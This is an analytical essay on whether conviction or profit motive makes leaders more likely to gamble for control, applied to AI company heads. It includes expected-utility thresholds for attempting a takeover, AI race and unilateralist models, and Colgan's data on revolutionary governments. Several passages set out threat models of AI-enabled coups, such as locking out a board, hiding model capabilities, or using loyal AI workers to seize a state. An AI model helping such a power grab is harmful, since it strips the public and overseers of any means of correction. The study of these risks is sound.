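# Ideological conviction and risk-taking among leaders, from revolutionaries to technologists

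## The question and the distinctions it depends on

Political scientists and psychologists have long studied how leaders' beliefs, temperament and past experience affect the risks they take. Leaders who came to power through revolution or rebellion start more international disputes than other leaders, though it is harder to say why. Revolutionaries usually believe in a cause, but they have also already risked their lives on something unlikely to succeed. Either the belief or a taste for such risks might explain what they do in office.

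A similar question applies to the people who run companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some of them describe their work as a turning point in history, and some researchers think the technology could let a very small group take control of a country. Would a leader who believes in such a mission be more or less likely to attempt to take control than one motivated by money?

Money looks like a weak reason to try to seize power. When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026, the offering price made each of its seven co-founders worth about $20 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each*. Someone that rich can already buy nearly anything for sale, and if he tried to seize power and failed, he would probably lose both his fortune and his liberty. But a person who thinks the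 fate of humanity depends on who controls AI can still have almost everything to gain, however rich he is.

### How far wealth weakens the money motive

An extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. In economists' classic account of how much less, utility (a measure of how good an outcome is for somebody) rises with the logarithm of income or wealth. *The limitarian implications of utilitarianism* (Quiggin, 2023) traces this account to the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. On a logarithmic scale equal ratios count equally, so going from $20 billion to $40 billion adds as much utility as going from $50,000 to $100,000. Falling from $20 billion to $20 million loses about ten times as much utility as the doubling adds, since the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9 and that of 2 is 0.69. A founder who cared only for money, and who stood either to double his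 $20 billion fortune or to drop to $20 million, would therefore want odds of about ten to one in his favour, even without counting the risk of prison.

A larger prize makes the gamble more attractive. On the same scale, a thousandfold gain balances a thousandfold loss, so even odds would be enough. But it is hard to say what, except perhaps power, $20 trillion would buy its owner that $20 billion would not.

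Surveys of well-being fit the logarithmic picture fairly well. *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021) drew on 1,725,994 reports in which 33,391 employed American adults recorded how they felt during the day. Well-being rose linearly with the logarithm of income, with no plateau above $75,000 a year, where earlier research had found one. Money therefore continues to matter at higher incomes, but each further dollar matters less. Data on the very rich are scarcer. For a long time, as Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues point out, knowledge about their happiness came from a single sample of 49 people on the 1983 *Forbes* list, who were somewhat happier than average earners living nearby. More recently, Matthew Killingsworth found that people worth millions or billions rated their satisfaction with life between 5.5 and 6 out of 7, against about 4.6 for people earning around $100,000, as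 reported in BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money happiness researcher finds* (2024). Someone near 6 on that scale can lose much more satisfaction than they can gain.

All this assumes that people want money in order to live well, but the behaviour of the rich suggests that many of them want it for other reasons. In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, Carroll (1998) argued that the richest households save more than they would if they were saving only for their own or their heirs' future spending. Carroll thought the simplest explanation was that they value wealth for its own sake, or that unspent wealth brings them something like power or social status. Francis (2008) built a model of lifetime saving in which people value wealth for itself, and it reproduced much of the concentration of wealth in the United States. People in the model became less averse to risk as they grew richer,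 so a billionaire who values wealth this way might be more willing to take risks than someone who is merely well off.

Great wealth therefore weakens the desire for money to spend, but not the desire for money as a measure of success, and still less the desire for money as a means of control. Elon Musk made this point about himself in October 2025, when he was worth about $455 billion and was defending a plan to pay him up to $1 trillion in Tesla stock. "It's not like I'm going to go spend the money," he told investors (Fore, 2025, *Elon Musk defends $1 trillion pay package*). He wanted enough votes to have a "strong influence" over the "robot army" that Tesla might build, but few enough that shareholders could still dismiss him if he went insane.

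Anthropic's founders can also give away money without giving up control to the same degree. They have made a revocable pledge to give 80% of their shares to philanthropy. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) notes that under the structure planned for the share sale, the seven founders would together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and each could give away 98% of their stake and still help decide how to cast those votes. A separate trust would have the authority to appoint most of the board. *Dario Amodei's 80% pledge is 'voluntary, revocable', Anthropic says* (Dina, 2026) reports that Amodei, the chief executive, can also vote the shares he has sent to two charity funds. A leader's generosity with money is therefore poor evidence of how much control that leader wants, though none of this shows a wish for unaccountable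 power.

### Conviction, risk tolerance, ambition and overconfidence

People who worry about zealous leaders tend to run four traits together.

Ideological conviction is firm belief in a doctrine or mission about how society should change, which the believer treats as a reason to act. Risk tolerance is willingness to accept a gamble instead of a safe outcome with the same expected value, whatever the motive. Someone who is as willing to toss a coin for $200 as to take a certain $100 is risk tolerant, even without any ideological conviction. Personal ambition is the desire for power, standing or wealth for oneself. Overconfidence is being more certain of one's beliefs, including beliefs about one's own chances, than the evidence supports.

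Conviction, ambition, risk tolerance and overconfidence can each lead to the same reckless act, but for different reasons. Conviction and ambition both raise what success seems to be worth, but an ambitious leader loses interest if a rival will be the one to rule, while a believer should be content as long as the cause wins. Risk tolerance doesn't change the value of success, but it makes the gap between triumph and ruin easier to accept. Overconfidence distorts a leader's estimate of the odds, so even a thoroughly cautious person can take a gamble without realizing it.

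Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany shows how far two of these can diverge. Ellis, Stam and Horowitz (2016), in *What Motivates Leaders To Go To War?*, describe a project that scored more than 2,500 national leaders for their propensity to take risks, using their life experiences. Leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat came out as more prone to risk, and the Kaiser, who took Germany into the First World War, is the illustration they choose. Yet he was no revolutionary. He inherited his throne and had every reason to preserve the order that had given it to him. His risk tolerance was high, and his conviction, in the sense of a doctrine for changing society, was low. (A score of this kind gives averages, not verdicts. Jimmy Carter also served without seeing combat, in submarines, and few people thought him an aggressive president.)

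Risk tolerance, overconfidence and conviction are hard to separate in rebels. Ellis and colleagues point out that coups and rebellions fail much more often than they succeed, so the choice to rebel is already a gamble, and that a rebel who ends up in power has just had an experience suggesting that he tends to win. The same person can therefore be risk-tolerant at the start and overconfident by the end, with strong convictions throughout. The fact that former rebels fight more does not, alone, show which of these traits is responsible.

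Ambition and conviction can also merge when a leader comes to think that the cause needs him in particular, because everyone else who might do the job is foolish or wicked. Whatever serves his position then seems to him to serve the cause, and he may be unable to say which he is pursuing.

### What counts as a gamble for control

A gamble for control is an attempt to gain lasting, unaccountable power, with severe consequences for the leader if it fails. For the head of an AI company, the smallest such gamble would be to defy the company's own board, for example by refusing to leave when dismissed and locking the directors out of the systems they are supposed to oversee. A larger one would be to defy a government by hiding what the company's models can do or continuing to run them after an order to stop. The largest would be to use AI systems to take over a state. Forethought's *AI-Enabled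 Coups* (2025) treats this as possible even in established democracies, because AI workers and soldiers loyal to one person could replace the many people whose cooperation a coup has always needed.

The words "lasting", "unaccountable" and "dearly" all matter in the definition of a gamble for control. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to TIME, he got his job back five days later, after a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, and two of the three directors who had fired him resigned. The episode is useful evidence about how well boards restrain founders, but it falls well short of a gamble for control as defined here. OpenAI then set about building a new board, so Altman still had one to answer to, and he risked little by trying to recover a post he had already lost.

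The definition also excludes ordinary business risk. A chief executive who borrows billions for data centres may ruin the shareholders, but courts, regulators and voters have the same powers over the company whether the investment succeeds or fails.

Racing to build a dangerous technology is easier to confuse with a bid for power, since the stakes can be just as large. Umoh observes in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that AI leaders concede their technology could be catastrophic but still race to make it more powerful. One insider quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) believes that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence, which means making AI far more capable than people reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. A leader who races under those conditions is gambling with other people's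 lives, but may have no wish to rule them and may be obeying every law and answering to every shareholder. However, Forethought judges the risk of a coup to be significantly higher if a single project is developing the most advanced systems, so a leader who raced for innocent reasons and won might gain an unsought opportunity to seize power.

### Mission-driven and profit-seeking leaders

A mission-driven leader judges outcomes mainly by what happens to the cause or the world, while a profit-seeking leader judges them mainly by personal or company wealth. The difference is one of degree, and most founders fall somewhere between the two extremes.

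A company's stated mission is weak evidence of where its leader falls on that line, because nearly all AI companies state one, and it also helps a profit-seeker hire people and reassure regulators. Commitments that require a sacrifice are more informative. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that AI founders doubted the traditional profit motive and adopted some of the most ambitious forms of "prosocial" corporate governance, meaning legal structures meant to hold a company to aims other than profit. OpenAI's directors, for example, owed shareholders no duty to increase profits. The founders who set up such structures gave something up, but they also limited ordinary investors' influence, which suits a founder who likes control as much as one who distrusts markets.

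Success makes it harder to tell conviction from the desire for money. As Anthropic prepared to sell shares, Amodei was reportedly worried that AI workers were putting money ahead of the mission, and the company was asking job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. That question only makes sense where both motives are present and hard to tell apart.

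Outsiders do no better at explaining the leaders themselves. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) condenses a book by the journalist Kevin Roose into three short portraits. It presents Amodei as a man who thinks he is building something like the atomic bomb and must get there before reckless people do. It describes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a scientist in a race he never wanted, and Altman as a superb salesman whose purpose "is the mystery". These are one journalist's impressions of another journalist's impressions, so they are weak evidence, but even portraits meant to explain what drives these men leave Altman's purpose unexplained.

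Fiction may describe leaders' motives more realistically than a typology would. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a chief executive who wants the best possible future for humankind and also likes being in charge. When the government threatens to push him aside, the same action serves both motives, so he never has to find out which is stronger.

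### Why nobody can test the question directly

There is no known case of an AI company leader attempting a takeover, so nobody can compare leaders who tried with those who did not. The absence of attempts is not very reassuring. In 2025 Forethought judged that an AI-enabled coup would require systems far more capable than any that then existed, and suggested that leaders might contemplate seizing power only if a clear opportunity arose. If so, leaders have behaved well so far without having faced the temptation. Older history is of limited help because coups almost never happen in mature democracies, as 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes, and the leading American companies are based in one. Forecasters have still published probabilities, but these are judgements. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) says that its figures mix gut estimates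 with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates.

Researchers have to rely largely on people who resemble AI leaders in some respects. Statistics on heads of state cover thousands of leaders and real uses of force, but heads of state, unlike AI leaders, usually command an army. Case histories give much better evidence of motive, though historians choose their cases knowing how they ended. Psychologists can measure conviction and overconfidence separately in experiments and surveys, but mostly among ordinary people with little at stake. Founders and chief executives of other firms are the closest match by occupation, but they mostly risk capital. The filings, emails, essays and speeches of AI leaders come from the people in question, though many of them were writing for an audience.

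## A model of when a leader would gamble for control

A leader deciding whether to gamble for control weighs three outcomes. If he holds back, he keeps the status quo, which is worth S to him. If he tries and succeeds, he gets something worth W, and if he tries and fails, something worth L. S, W and L are utilities, so they can cover money, prison, reputation, the state of the world or anything else he cares about.

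Suppose the attempt would succeed with probability p. Its expected value is pW + (1 − p)L, and a leader who goes by expected value will try when that exceeds S. Rearranging gives the threshold probability, the lowest chance of success at which he would prefer the gamble:

p > (S − L) / (W − L)

The numerator is how much worse off failure would leave him than doing nothing, and the denominator is how much better off success would leave him than failure. A leader who is comfortable now and would be ruined by failure has a fraction close to one, so he will gamble only if he is almost certain to succeed. If failure would leave him hardly worse off than he already expects to be, the fraction is close to zero and a slim chance of success is enough. If success would be no better than the status quo, no chance of success is high enough to justify the gamble.

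S is the value of what the leader expects to happen if he does nothing, including what his rivals may do. That future can be much worse than the present. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for any AI leader.

### A leader who wants money

Suppose a founder has $10 billion, and would have $10 trillion if he won control and $1 million if he failed. If his utility is the base-10 logarithm of his wealth, the three outcomes are worth 10, 13 and 6, and he would try only if his chance of success were above (10 − 6)/(13 − 6), or 57%. He needs better than even odds, even though winning would multiply his fortune by a thousand, because failing would divide it by ten thousand. If the risk of prison lowered the value of failure from 6 to 3, the threshold would rise to 70%. A founder with only $100 million would accept worse odds, with a threshold of 29% for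 the original prize and penalty.

If utility is instead linear in money, so that each dollar counts as much as the last, the threshold drops to about 0.1% for the same fortune, prize and penalty. The desire for money therefore makes a rich man cautious only if extra money is worth less and less to him. Few people value money for their own use linearly, but someone who plans to give it away may come close, because the problems he hopes to solve could absorb far more than he has. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, reasoned about his own fortune this way.

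### A leader who wants a cause to win

For a mission-driven leader, the scale might measure how well the world goes, from 0 to 100. Suppose he puts success at 100 and the status quo at only 40, because a rival he distrusts may win. He puts failure at 30, because it would leave the world little worse than he already expects. His threshold is (40 − 30)/(100 − 30), or about 14%.

A second leader also values the status quo at 40, but thinks a failed attempt would discredit the cause for good, so he values failure at 0. He suspects that winning by force would corrupt whatever came after, so he values such a victory at only 60. His threshold is 40/60, or 67%, which is higher than the profit-seeker's. The two believers may share a doctrine and hold it with equal fervour, but they disagree about what failure would do to the cause and how much a seized victory would be worth.

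Caring twice as much about the cause doubles S, W and L, so the threshold doesn't change. But real leaders also care about their own fortunes, so the strength of their conviction does affect the threshold. If a leader adds the profit-seeker's calculation to the believer's, his threshold always falls between their two thresholds, and it moves towards the believer's as he gives the cause more weight. In the table, a weight of 0.1 means that ten points on the world scale matter as much to him as a tenfold change in his wealth.

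| Weight on the cause | Believer who fears a rival | Believer who fears ruining the cause |
|---|---|---|
| None (money only) | 57% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 62% |
| 1 | 18% | 66% |
| Cause only | 14% | 67% |

Stronger conviction makes the first believer much more dangerous and the second slightly safer. What a leader believes determines whether conviction raises or lowers the danger, and the strength of the conviction determines only by how much.

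Several AI leaders have voiced the fear of a worse rival, which lowers S, the value a leader places on the status quo. The first believer might reach his figure of 40 by seeing an even chance that a rival wins, which he values at 10, and an even chance that nobody does, which he values at 70. If he came to think the rival nearly as good as himself, and valued the rival's victory at 90, S would be 80. Assuming that failure still leaves the world ten points worse off than the status quo, his threshold would rise from 14% to 33%. The fear has a larger effect if failure means the same total ruin whatever the rival is like. With failure at 0 and success at 100, the threshold falls from 80% to 10% as S falls from 80 to 10, because the leader has less to lose by gambling.

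It may be a mistake to treat the rival's behaviour as fixed, as this reasoning does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes a similar argument, that whatever the other side does, each side does better by racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). It argues that the gains from racing may be smaller than they look, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A leader who prepared to seize control would likewise give his rivals a reason to move first, and so help to bring about the future he feared.

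### Value in the act itself, and mistaken odds

So far the attempt has mattered only for its outcome, but some people also value the act itself. Apolte (2015), in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution*, sets out a similar calculation for people thinking of turning against a dictator. It separates rewards that come only if the dictator falls, such as a post in the new government, from "expressive" rewards that come either way, such as the feeling of having taken part in a historic moment. An expressive reward adds the same amount to the value of success and of failure. If the first believer gains ten points just from standing up for his cause, his threshold falls from 14% to zero, and he will try even with no chance of winning. Tullock, an economist, doubted that such rewards decide who rules. He expected the danger to a dictator to come from high officials with something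 to gain.

Moral scruples have the opposite effect. If the first believer deducts 35 points for the wrong of seizing power, whether or not he succeeds, his threshold rises to 64%. If he deducts more than 60 points, he will never try. But a large enough prize can outweigh a scruple of this kind. Suppose he deducts 60 points but values success at 1,000 points instead of 100, perhaps because he now counts all future generations. His threshold is then about 7%.

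A leader who holds an absolute moral limit against seizing control will rule it out whatever the odds of success or the size of the prize. Such a limit matters most for mission-driven leaders, because they may see the prize as almost unlimited.

The leader also has to estimate p, and he acts on that estimate. Suppose the true chance of success is 10% but a leader believes it is 20%. The first believer, with his threshold of 14%, goes ahead. He thinks the attempt is worth 44 points on average, but it is really worth 37, less than the 40 he would get by doing nothing. The second believer can make the same mistake without harm, because 20% is still far below his threshold of 67%. Overconfidence is therefore most dangerous in a leader with a low threshold. If people with strong convictions are also more overconfident, as some experiments suggest, overconfidence and a low threshold may often occur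 together.

### Why minding who wins makes a race more dangerous

Leaders who aren't trying to take over anything can still accept danger in order to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, there is a disaster.

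A team gets a utility of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival team's AI succeeds, the first team gets 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose n teams have all chosen the same safety level, s, and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, which is the chance that the AI works multiplied by how much the team minds somebody else having it. The expected gain from the cut is therefore εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which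 happens at s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

With five teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, the probability of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers it to 60%, and at e = 0.2 every team takes full precautions. The teams also do badly by their own standards. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff in this race. With five teams and full enmity, the payoff is 0.04, compared with 0.2 if all five took full precautions.

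The model doesn't tie enmity to ideology, and a profit-seeker may hate losing. But he would usually much prefer a competitor getting rich to an AI disaster, so his e is well below 1. A leader who expects his rival to build a tyranny may have an e close to 1. Armstrong and colleagues mention that e could exceed 1 for teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's triumph, though they leave that case aside. A mission-driven leader who thinks that all the leading teams want roughly what he wants has an e near 0, and would take fewer risks in a race than the profit-seeker.

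The result about enmity holds whatever the teams know about one another's capabilities, but the effect of that knowledge on risk differs between models. In this model, knowing capabilities makes the race riskier. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67% once each team knows its own capability. In a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarized in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing a risk of disaster, and they find it harder to keep to a slower pace when capabilities are hidden.

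There is some experimental evidence that competition leads people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. Their attitudes to risk alone did not explain these choices. But players in an idealised game have little reason to think that a rival's victory would ruin the world, so the experiment is better evidence about competition than about conviction.

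### Several leaders with good intentions

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that even when every leader wants only what is best for everybody, the group will act too often if any one of them can act alone. Each leader forms an honest but imperfect estimate of how much good the action would do. If the action is harmful, most of them will probably see this, but it will still happen if the most optimistic leader mistakes it for a good one.

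If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, the probability that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. (Here p is the chance of misjudgement, not of success.) If each leader has a 10% chance of misjudging, the probability is 41% with five leaders and 65% with ten. The calculation doesn't assume that any of them is selfish or biased towards action.

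The 41% figure assumes that the leaders make mistakes independently. AI leaders know each other, hire from the same places and read many of the same arguments, so their mistakes probably overlap. If they always erred together, the risk would be only 10%, and the actual risk for a group like this is likely somewhere in between. The model also assumes that an action is equally good whoever takes it, which few people believe about taking control of a country. Each leader may think his own rule would be good and anyone else's disastrous. The calculation still holds in that case, because the risk is still the chance that at least one of them is wrong about himself.

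A leader's fear of a rival can be mistaken. Bostrom and colleagues describe Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realized in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he worried that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

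Bostrom and colleagues offer several remedies. A sufficiently rational person can assume that he is the most optimistic member of the group and lower his estimate of the action's value. In one version of their model, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, he should act only if his estimate exceeds 0.54 when two people could act, and 1 when four could. People who cannot do this calculation can follow the law, take a vote or let one member of the group decide, whatever they privately think. To accept any of these remedies, a leader has to treat being the only one convinced as a reason for doubt, and a committed leader may instead see it as proof of his courage.

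The main objection is that mavericks seem to have done a lot of good in the past. Bostrom and colleagues admit this, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of his peers would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes the same objection to their argument. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some extra boldness did them good. The objection has less force against a gamble for control, because Ellsberg gave the public information and let them judge it, whereas a leader who gained lasting, unaccountable power would take away other people's means of correcting his mistake.

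### Rulers who want consumption and rulers who want power

The economist Ronald Wintrobe (1990), in *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian*, considers how motives might affect a ruler who already has control, contrasting two extreme kinds of dictator. The "tinpot" wants the fruits of office, such as palaces and Swiss bank accounts, and spends as little as he can on staying in power. The "totalitarian" wants as much power over the population as he can get. According to a review by Caplan (1999), dictators in a later version of the theory maximize a weighted average of power and personal consumption, so most would fall between the two extremes. Wintrobe (1998), in *The tinpot and the totalitarian*, lists Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines and the Shah of Iran among the tinpots, and links totalitarian rule, as in Nazi Germany and the Communist dictatorships, to "Utopian goals".

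Both kinds of dictator stay in power through repression and loyalty, but they respond differently to changes in the economy. When growth makes people more loyal, a tinpot has more power than he needs, so he represses less and spends the savings on himself. When the economy shrinks, he has to repress more to survive. A totalitarian already represses up to the point where any more would lose him so much loyalty that his power would fall. Growth makes people more loyal and lets him repress more, while decline forces him to repress less. A ruler therefore reaches a point where he has enough power only if he wants it for consumption rather than for its own sake.

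Islam and Winer (2001), in *Tinpots, Totalitarians (and Democrats)*, tested these predictions on 128 countries between 1967 and 1992. In the countries they classed as totalitarian, growth went with less freedom, as Wintrobe predicted. In the tinpot countries, economic decline generally went with less freedom, which also fits his predictions, but in some of their estimates growth did too, which does not fit. The test is weaker evidence about motives than it seems, because Islam and Winer had no measure of what rulers wanted. They instead sorted countries by how free they were in 1988 and counted the least free as totalitarian. Their results show that very repressive governments respond to growth differently from milder ones, but do not show that rulers' motives explain the difference.

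Wintrobe's totalitarian is also an imperfect model of a mission-driven leader, because he maximizes power rather than the success of a cause. Wintrobe's rarer "timocrat", who maximizes the welfare of his people, is closer, at least to how such leaders see themselves. Islam and Winer explain that a timocrat avoids spending on staying in power, so he is always at risk of being overthrown by somebody more willing to repress. Wintrobe expected few such rulers and named no contemporary ones. A leader thinking of seizing power for everyone's benefit would probably have to become more repressive afterwards or lose power to someone who was. Either prospect is a reason for him to value success nearer to 60 than to 100.

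Caplan objects that Wintrobe explains too much by self-interest. Most people gain nothing material by helping or resisting a dictator, since they will live under the result whatever they do. Caplan thinks that people act in politics mainly to express what they believe, and that risking one's life is a perfectly rational way to stand up for what is right, even though it would be a foolish way to get rich. He also disputes Wintrobe's claim that two decades of growth in China had not relaxed repression at all, answering that the atrocities under Mao were far worse than what followed.

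A different objection applies to sorting rulers by what they want. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, reviewed the models that came after Wintrobe's and found that most assume dictators and democrats both want to stay in office, advance an ideology and enrich themselves. In these models, dictators behave worse because fewer people can stop them. On this view, the head of an AI company could keep the same motives throughout his career and be harmless as long as a board, a court or a government could remove him.

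## Statistical studies of revolutionary governments and war

A revolution usually changes both who rules a country and which institutions can stop the ruler. Revolutions therefore provide evidence about leaders' motives and the limits on their power, but the effects of the two are hard to separate. Most of the statistical evidence comes from the political scientist Jeff Colgan, who listed revolutionary governments since 1945 and compared how often revolutionary and other governments started disputes with foreign states.

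Earlier scholars disagreed about which governments to count as revolutionary. Stephen Walt's book *Revolution and War* (1996) focused on ten clear cases, while another scholar counted 24 revolutions during the Cold War alone. Scholars who choose their own cases may unintentionally favor those that suit their theory. *Oil and Revolutionary Governments* (Colgan 2010) tried to avoid this by applying one set of written rules to every government.

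### How Colgan identified revolutionary governments

Colgan treated each leader's unbroken period in office as one government, and first asked how the leader had come to power. He counted the route as irregular if the leader had used armed force against his own state as an integral part of his rise, or if mass demonstrations or an uprising, peaceful or violent, had helped decide who took over. Lenin and Stalin meet this test as senior leaders of the Russian Revolution, but Nikita Khrushchev does not, because he fought in the Red Army as a young man but held no leadership role. Hitler meets it even though he took office legally, because he had gained national influence by leading a failed coup in the 1920s.

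Colgan counted a government as revolutionary only if it took power irregularly and then made radical changes in at least three of seven areas: how the national executive is chosen and what powers it has, who owns property, the relationship between state and religion, the official ideology, the name of the state, the legal standing of ethnic groups and of women, and whether a revolutionary council or committee governs. The second condition excludes the many officers who seize power and leave society largely unchanged. Colgan drew the seven areas from well-known revolutions in China, Cuba, Ethiopia, Iran and Nicaragua. Iran's 1979 revolution easily qualifies because it replaced a monarch with a clerical Supreme Leader, put clerics in charge of politics, segregated the sexes and renamed the country the Islamic Republic of Iran.

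Colgan compared each government with the one before it, so turning a theocracy into a monarchy would count as much as turning a monarchy into a theocracy. He also judged governments only by their domestic policy. If invading a neighbour had helped a government count as revolutionary, the finding that revolutionary governments are aggressive would have been partly true by definition.

Colgan excluded leaders whom foreign powers had installed after a major war, because such leaders often cannot act freely, especially in foreign affairs. He also excluded the founding governments of new states, because there is often no earlier government to compare them with. Excluding founders probably removes a number of independence leaders who were as committed, and as used to violence, as any revolutionary on the list.

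At least two people coded every case independently and flagged the borderline ones. The data covered 1,076 governments in 170 countries between 1945 and 2001, and the coders classed 84 of them, or about 8%, as revolutionary. The coding was based on what leaders did, and Colgan had no measure of what they believed. Most leaders who overturn a country's religion, property and constitution presumably act from conviction, but an opportunist can do the same to stay in power.

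### How often revolutionary governments start disputes

Colgan wanted to explain militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. He took his list of disputes from the Correlates of War project, a long-running database, and counted how many each state launched as the aggressor each year. The aggressor is the state that wants to change the existing situation by force, so a government that masses troops on a border to claim a province is the aggressor even if the other side shoots first.

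Raw totals would be misleading because revolutionary governments are more common in poor, populous and autocratic countries. Colgan therefore used a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of rare events, and adjusted for population, income per person, the number of bordering states, the level of democracy, the Muslim share of the population, region, major-power status, the Cold War and the time since the country's last dispute. He then used the model to predict the number of disputes for a typical country of 8.3 million people, varying only whether its government was revolutionary and whether it was an oil exporter. He counted a country as an oil exporter, or "petrostate", in any year when its net oil exports were worth at least 10% of its gross domestic product.

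| Type of state | Predicted disputes launched per year | 95% confidence interval | About one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not revolutionary, not an oil exporter | 0.11 | 0.09 to 0.13 | 9 years |
| Revolutionary, not an oil exporter | 0.16 | 0.13 to 0.21 | 6 years |
| Not revolutionary, oil exporter | 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.13 | 11 years |
| Revolutionary, oil exporter | 0.39 | 0.22 to 0.67 | 2½ years |

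Without oil, a revolutionary government launches 46% more disputes than an ordinary one, or one extra dispute in every 20 years of revolutionary rule. In most years such a government launches none, and many disputes end well short of war. With oil, the difference between revolutionary and other governments is six times as large, at about one extra dispute every three years. The estimate for revolutionary oil exporters has a wide interval, so their true rate could be little more than half the estimate or nearly double it.

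A dispute abroad shows how willing a leader is to use force when the result is uncertain, though he already rules his country and so is not gambling for control of it.

Countries also differ in ways that are hard to measure, such as old grievances or an awkward position on the map. Colgan therefore compared each country only with itself at other times, so that nothing permanent about a country could explain the result. Revolutionary governments still launched more disputes. He also matched each year's disputes to the previous year's conditions, in case the disputes were causing the revolutions, and the results barely changed. These checks cannot rule out a slow-building crisis, such as a worsening feud with a neighbour, that first brings down a government and then leads its successor into a dispute.

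Colgan tested his definition by loosening and then tightening it. When he looked at every leader who had taken power irregularly, those who had not gone on to transform society were less aggressive than the revolutionaries, even if they had come to power by force. When he kept only the eleven clearest cases, among them Mao Zedong, Fidel Castro, Ayatollah Khomeini and Pol Pot, the effect grew. These results suggest that a violent rise to power is not the whole explanation, and that something about radical programmes, or the people who carry them out, matters. But radical programmes also destroy more of a country's institutions, so the results don't show that belief makes the difference.

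In Colgan's simplest model, more democratic countries launched fewer disputes, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once he added revolutionary government. Part of dictatorships' reputation for aggression may therefore come from the minority that began in revolution.

### Why revolutionaries might start more disputes

One of Colgan's two explanations is a selection effect. Rebellion is so risky that people who take power this way are, on average, more tolerant of risk than people who inherit power or win an election. Colgan (2013) repeats the argument in *Domestic Revolutionary Leaders and International Conflict*. Kim (2016), in *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing*, supports it with Walt's remark that even weak and corrupt states usually have far greater resources than the people trying to overthrow them, so it is surprising that any revolution succeeds.

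Colgan thinks that the struggle also changes the people who survive it. Having solved their largest political problem by force, they come to think of force as an easy solution. They have learned to organize large numbers of people for violence, and they take office with a population already mobilized to fight. He claims only that revolutions favour certain traits more often than other routes to power do, not that all revolutionaries share a single personality.

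The other explanation is that revolutionary leaders face fewer constraints. Revolutionaries take over or dismantle the institutions that might have restrained them, and because they direct this process, they can prevent equally strong ones from replacing them. The leader can then easily ignore or remove members of the political elite who disagree. Colgan notes that this freedom may not last. As new institutions develop and political life becomes more regular, the leader may in time be constrained again.

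Leaders who are willing to take risks are most dangerous when nobody can overrule them. A strong party can restrain a reckless leader, and even an unconstrained leader may prefer peace. Colgan's explanation leaves the role of ideology fairly open. He describes revolutionary leaders as both more accepting of risk and more eager to change the international order, but a leader might have either trait without the other.

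### What oil income changes

Colgan had set out to explain why oil exporters fight so much. Between 1945 and 2001 they took part in an average of 0.69 disputes a year, against 0.44 for other states. They launched disputes at a rate 94% higher than other states, but were on the defending side at a rate only 30% higher. This is evidence against the common assumption that they fight more because other countries want their oil. In the regression, revolutionary exporters accounted for nearly all of the extra aggression. Other oil exporters launched no more disputes than comparable states without oil, and possibly fewer.

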